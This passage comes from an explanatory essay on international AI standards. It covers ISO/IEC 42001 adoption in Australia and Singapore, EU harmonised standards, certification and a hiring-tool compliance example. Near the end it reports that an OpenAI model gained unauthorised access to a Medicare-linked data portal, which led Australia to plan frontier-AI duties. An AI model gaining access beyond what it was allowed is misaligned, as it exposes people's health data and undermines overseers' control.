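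The remaining standards have taken longer. In November 2025 about 200 people registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen, where Commission officials supported the October measures and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A small drafting group may make better use of the available experts, but it does not increase their number. In July 2026 ILNAS still listed the European standards on risk management, bias, datasets and cybersecurity as under development.

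Cooperation with SC 42 continued. Observers from Japan and Canada attended the Copenhagen meeting, and the joint standards for logging and language processing remained in development. In April 2026, CEN and ISO also issued new guidelines for the Vienna Agreement, which clarify how the Commission's assessments fit into joint projects. This suggests that both organisations expect to keep writing harmonised standards together, though the guidelines cover every industry and are not a response to the AI dispute in particular.

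The record is mixed for Jacquet's hopes. Countries have been able to share standards on vocabulary, logging and the general management of AI. Sharing a standard is harder when it has to satisfy one region's law by a fixed date, because that region then needs to control both the text and the timetable. Her view that laws will differ while practice converges works less well when the law depends on a standard to define the practice.

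The dispute also shows a limit to what a country like Australia can achieve by taking part. To lead a joint project, CEN needs the support of ISO members outside CEN, such as Australia. Neither Australia's position in this dispute nor Jacquet's is known. If the ISO members outside CEN refuse, Europe can write the standard alone. Australia could then comment on the draft but not vote on it, and its companies would still encounter the standard when they sell high-risk AI in the EU. ISO could later adopt the European standard, but it rarely does this. Of the about 1,500 standards ISO published in 2025, nine were adopted from CEN.

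## How shared standards could serve Australia and other middle powers

A middle power is a country with enough wealth and expertise to influence international rules, usually by working with others, but not enough power to set them alone, as the United States or China sometimes can. Australia, Canada and South Korea are common examples, though definitions vary. Scholars more often call Singapore a small state, but it has similar reasons to care about shared rules. Jacquet doesn't use the term "middle power" in her interview, but it fits her view of Australia's position.

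### Why she wants Australia to help write the rules

Asked on Technology and Security which AI conversation Australia would regret not having, Jacquet said the country should stop treating regulation, good practice and risk management as purely Australian matters. AI supply chains cross borders, she said, and "Australia is no longer an island at the bottom of the map". She had seen the same interdependence in privacy, cybersecurity and the COVID pandemic.

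An Australian company might build its product on an American model, keep its data with a foreign cloud provider and sell to a customer in Germany. Foreign rules would affect what it can offer even if Australia passed no AI law. If Australians stay out of the standards committees, the company will have to follow requirements that others wrote with different businesses in mind.

This is close to official policy. The Australian Government wants international standards to reflect the country's values, innovations and expertise, and says they make trade easier. It also worked with India, Japan and the United States on principles that favour voluntary, industry-led standards.

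Jacquet thinks Australia has to look after its data as well as standards. Asked about dependence on foreign technology, she said a country should know and protect its strengths, and named Australia's good-quality data as one. She has worked on plans for a record of Australian datasets, and thinks a country that gives its data away could lose a lot.

### The bridge between Australia and Singapore

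The podcast host objected that the world is becoming more fragmented. Jacquet answered, "You build bridges", and gave the example of Australia and Singapore both adopting ISO/IEC 42001.

The dates are mostly supported. Standards Australia (2024) announced its adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 on 16 February 2024, and the catalogue entry for Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) confirms that the text is identical to the international one. Jacquet says Australia was the first country to adopt the standard, but this remains unconfirmed. Standards Australia called the standard the first of its kind but did not claim to be the first to adopt it.

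Jacquet says the Singapore launch took place in February 2025, at a joint session with Australia. SUTD's *Launch of Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025), from a Singapore university with a member of the national AI committee on its staff, gives the date as 17 February. RIMAS's *Singapore Standard ISO / IEC 42001*, from the country's risk managers' association, gives it as 19 February. Neither account mentions Australia, so the evidence for a joint event is Jacquet's own recollection.

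The adoption gives companies in the two countries a common description of good practice. An Australian supplier can tell a buyer in Singapore how it assigns responsibility for its AI, and the buyer can compare the answer with a document it already knows. But whether the buyer should rely on an Australian certificate depends on how good the certifier is.

Singapore has started to deal with this. On 17 February 2025 its accreditation council began accepting applications from companies that want to certify others under ISO/IEC 42001. The council assesses whether they are competent to do so, according to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). It also negotiates arrangements in which countries recognise each other's assessments. Jacquet did not mention such an arrangement for ISO/IEC 42001, and without one, countries share only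 the text of the standard.

Australia and Singapore also planned to map and align their AI rules and to make their tools for evaluating AI governance work together. They set out these plans in the Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation on artificial intelligence between Australia and Singapore* (2024), signed two months before the Singapore launch. But the memorandum creates no legal obligations and doesn't require either country's regulators to accept a certificate.

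A newer agreement looks more like middle powers acting as a group. In June 2026 the standards bodies of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea agreed to cooperate on AI before formal standards exist, according to EnterpriseSG (2026), which runs Singapore's standards programme. They plan joint trials in areas such as healthcare, and will work towards common positions and joint proposals in SC 42, where they have five votes between them.

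### How buyers give a voluntary standard force

Jacquet hopes buyers will come to ask for ISO/IEC 42001 as routinely as they ask for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Once enough suppliers are certified, buyers see a company without a certificate as a risk, even though no law requires certification.

EnterpriseSG published several companies' accounts of how this works. Handshakes, which sells corporate data, found that a security certificate may not let a company charge more, but lacking one can be "a deal-breaker". Its certificates helped it expand into Malaysia and Thailand, where public bodies and financial institutions often ask about security standards before they buy. EtonHouse, an education group with more than 100 schools, used ISO/IEC 27001 to get new schools abroad to follow the same security practices. It estimates that its IT and compliance teams can now handle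 20% more work.

There is much less experience with ISO/IEC 42001. WPH Digital, a Singapore company that provides AI services, obtained its certificate in February 2026 and by June reported about 30% more enquiries about AI work, with particular interest from Thailand and the Philippines. This is one company's experience over a few months, when many businesses were looking for AI services anyway, and the enquiries may not have led to sales. EnterpriseSG also chose these companies to promote standards, so it was unlikely to include a firm that paid for a certificate and gained nothing.

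The accounts make the commercial pressure believable, but they can't show how much extra trade a certificate brings. They also suggest that small suppliers will feel the pressure most. EnterpriseSG plans to use large, influential companies to spread standards through their supply chains. That should work, but a small supplier that depends on one of these companies will have little choice about paying for certification.

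Insurers could add to the pressure. Jacquet says they have not offered specific cover for AI so far, but that some are looking at which frameworks help manage its risks. She hopes they will eventually reward companies that follow good practice.

### Certification and justified trust

Jacquet works on certification because she thinks nobody can guarantee trust. People trust things for different reasons, and some trust technology far too easily. Her example is ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users put great faith in its psychological advice. She prefers to aim for "justified trust", an idea she credits to work in the UK. Under this approach, an independent body checks that the right controls are in place, and people then decide for themselves whether to use the system.

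This is a sensible aim, but it works only when buyers remember that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the supplier manages AI, not the product. An employer choosing a hiring tool should also ask for test results for the tool itself, preferably from tests on applicants like its own.

### One hiring tool in three markets

Suppose an Australian company with 40 employees sells software that ranks job applicants. It has customers in Australia and wants to sell in Singapore and the EU. It decides to follow ISO/IEC 42001.

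The company starts by listing all the AI it uses and deciding what its management system will cover. Standards Australia says this is often the hardest step. It then assesses the risks of the hiring tool, records where the training data came from, tests for bias and names the people responsible for fixing problems. An outside body examines the management system and issues a certificate.

Australia has no AI law specific to hiring tools, but general laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination still apply. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must also explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*. The company's customers may need to describe the hiring tool in these policies,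 and the company's existing records should contain most of the information they need.

In Singapore the company can show buyers the same certificate and test results. It will still need advice on local employment and data law.

The EU treats the tool as high-risk, so the company has more to do there:

| What the company already has | What it must add for the EU |
|---|---|
| An AI management system and certificate | Quality management that meets Article 17 of the AI Act, probably by following EN 18286 |
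| A general assessment of AI risks | An assessment of this tool's risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Records of its training data and bias tests | Evidence that the data are suitable for the people and places where employers will use the tool |
| Logs from the stages it chose to record | Logging throughout the tool's lifetime, with logs kept for at least six months |
| Instructions for human review | Evidence that a person can properly oversee the tool |

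The company must also sign an EU declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark. Because the company is based outside the EU, Article 22 of the Act requires it to appoint a representative there. The Act lets providers of hiring tools assess their own conformity, which may save the cost of an outside assessor but leaves a small company to interpret the law itself. The company has until 2 December 2027 to finish these steps.

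Much of the factual material carries over, so the company doesn't have to reconstruct where its data came from or work out again who is responsible for the tool. It may have to repeat some tests, though, because a bias test on Australian applicants is weak evidence of how the tool ranks people in Poland. Jacquet doesn't estimate how much money this reuse saves, which would depend heavily on how good the original records were.

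If European sales matter enough, the company might follow EN 18286 everywhere, since it has to do the extra work anyway. ISO/IEC 42001 would then be useful mainly for marketing, and European rules would shape the product. Jacquet could reply that the two standards have a lot in common, so influence over the international one is still worth having. Companies that sell only in Australia and Singapore would also avoid requirements they don't need.

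### What a shared standard may not achieve

Organisations can agree on a standard without realising that they interpret its words differently. Suppose one supplier tests whether its hiring tool selects men and women at the same rate, while another tests whether its own tool is equally accurate for both. A tool can pass one test and fail the other. Both suppliers could call their tools fair and hold the same certificate, so a buyer comparing the tools would learn little from the certificate.

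Countries that write separate standards can make the problem worse. A report on digital trade with Singapore by DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs and trade department, warns that national standards could become trade barriers and leave technologies unconnected, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. SC 42's work on vocabulary should help. The joint trials planned by the five standards bodies should also help if they lead to agreed testing methods.

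Taking part also takes money and time. The Australian Government says the programme it funded to support its technical experts in international standards work ran from 2023 to 2026. Jacquet's delegates are volunteers, so the end of that support could matter unless something replaces it. Standards Australia cites a 2025 World Bank report which found that many developing countries lack the resources and expertise to help set standards. Standards Australia helps Fiji and Tonga join international meetings, but a country that needs help to attend is unlikely to have much influence over the text of the standards.

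Large companies can afford to do much more. In April 2026 the AI Verify Foundation held an event in Singapore during SC 42's plenary week. The first panel, on gaps in AI standards, included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. One keynote speaker leads an SC 42 working group and is a senior director at Huawei. Although countries have equal votes, a company that can pay its experts to attend has an advantage over volunteers in the drafting. The event doesn't show that these companies control the standards, and their technical knowledge is useful.

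The best evidence that a smaller country can shape an international standard comes from solar power. Singapore wrote a national document on floating solar plants, drawing on the experience of Sembcorp, which runs a large one on a reservoir there. According to EnterpriseSG, the IEC, one of SC 42's two parent organisations, accepted that document in February 2023 as the basis for an international standard. This evidence is more specific than the evidence for Australia's influence on AI standards because it concerns a particular text.

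Singapore succeeded there because it had practical experience and arrived with a draft. Australia could try the same in an area of AI where its companies or public services have good evidence. But EnterpriseSG doesn't expect the solar standard to be published until October 2027, more than four and a half years after the IEC accepted the draft. An AI standard that took so long could be out of date by the time it was published. Sembcorp also gained credibility for its bids elsewhere in the region, so a country's influence may benefit the company that helped write the standard more than anyone else.

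The June 2026 agreement is a promising way to address both cost and influence, since five countries can share the work of preparing a proposal. It might also help with Europe, because the British Standards Institution belongs to CEN and CENELEC, which gives one of the five a voice in the European system that Australia lacks. But the agreement is new, and its members have only promised to work towards common positions.

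### Two meanings of "Australian standards"

Standards Australia is an independent, non-governmental organisation, and following its documents, including its edition of ISO/IEC 42001, is voluntary. The government's proposed "Australian Standards for AI" differ because Parliament would make them law.

The government began with data centres. In a speech on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese outlined mandatory rules that would make operators of large data centres put as much power into the grid as they use, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The government also created an Office of AI to coordinate its policy. According to PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), it asked in September for views on requirements for data centres and conditions for training AI models in Australia, including support for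 writers, artists and journalists.

The plan widened after OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into how the country handles such breaches, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). He also announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models.

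Mills lists six duties for these companies:

- keep security controls in place while developing and releasing models
- identify and manage serious risks
- let independent evaluators test their models
- report significant incidents to the government quickly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- update their practices as standards develop.

Mills expects legislation in early 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date for introducing it. The government has not decided which companies the law will cover or what the penalties will be. Jacquet has objected to laws that define advanced models by a number, so the government's choice of threshold will test whether her advice has had any effect.

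For businesses like the hiring-software company, which are not the main target of these rules, Australia still relies on existing laws and voluntary guidance. The National AI Centre revised that guidance in October 2025 into six practices, including testing, risk management and human control. A company could use ISO/IEC 42001 to put these practices into effect, but the government doesn't require companies to use it.

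The frontier rules may matter more for Jacquet's argument than the voluntary guidance. Independent evaluators will need agreed ways of testing a model, and a developer that sells the same model in many countries will not want different tests in each. Parliament could refer to international standards where suitable ones exist. If it writes purely Australian tests instead, it will add to the differences between countries that Jacquet wants standards to bridge.
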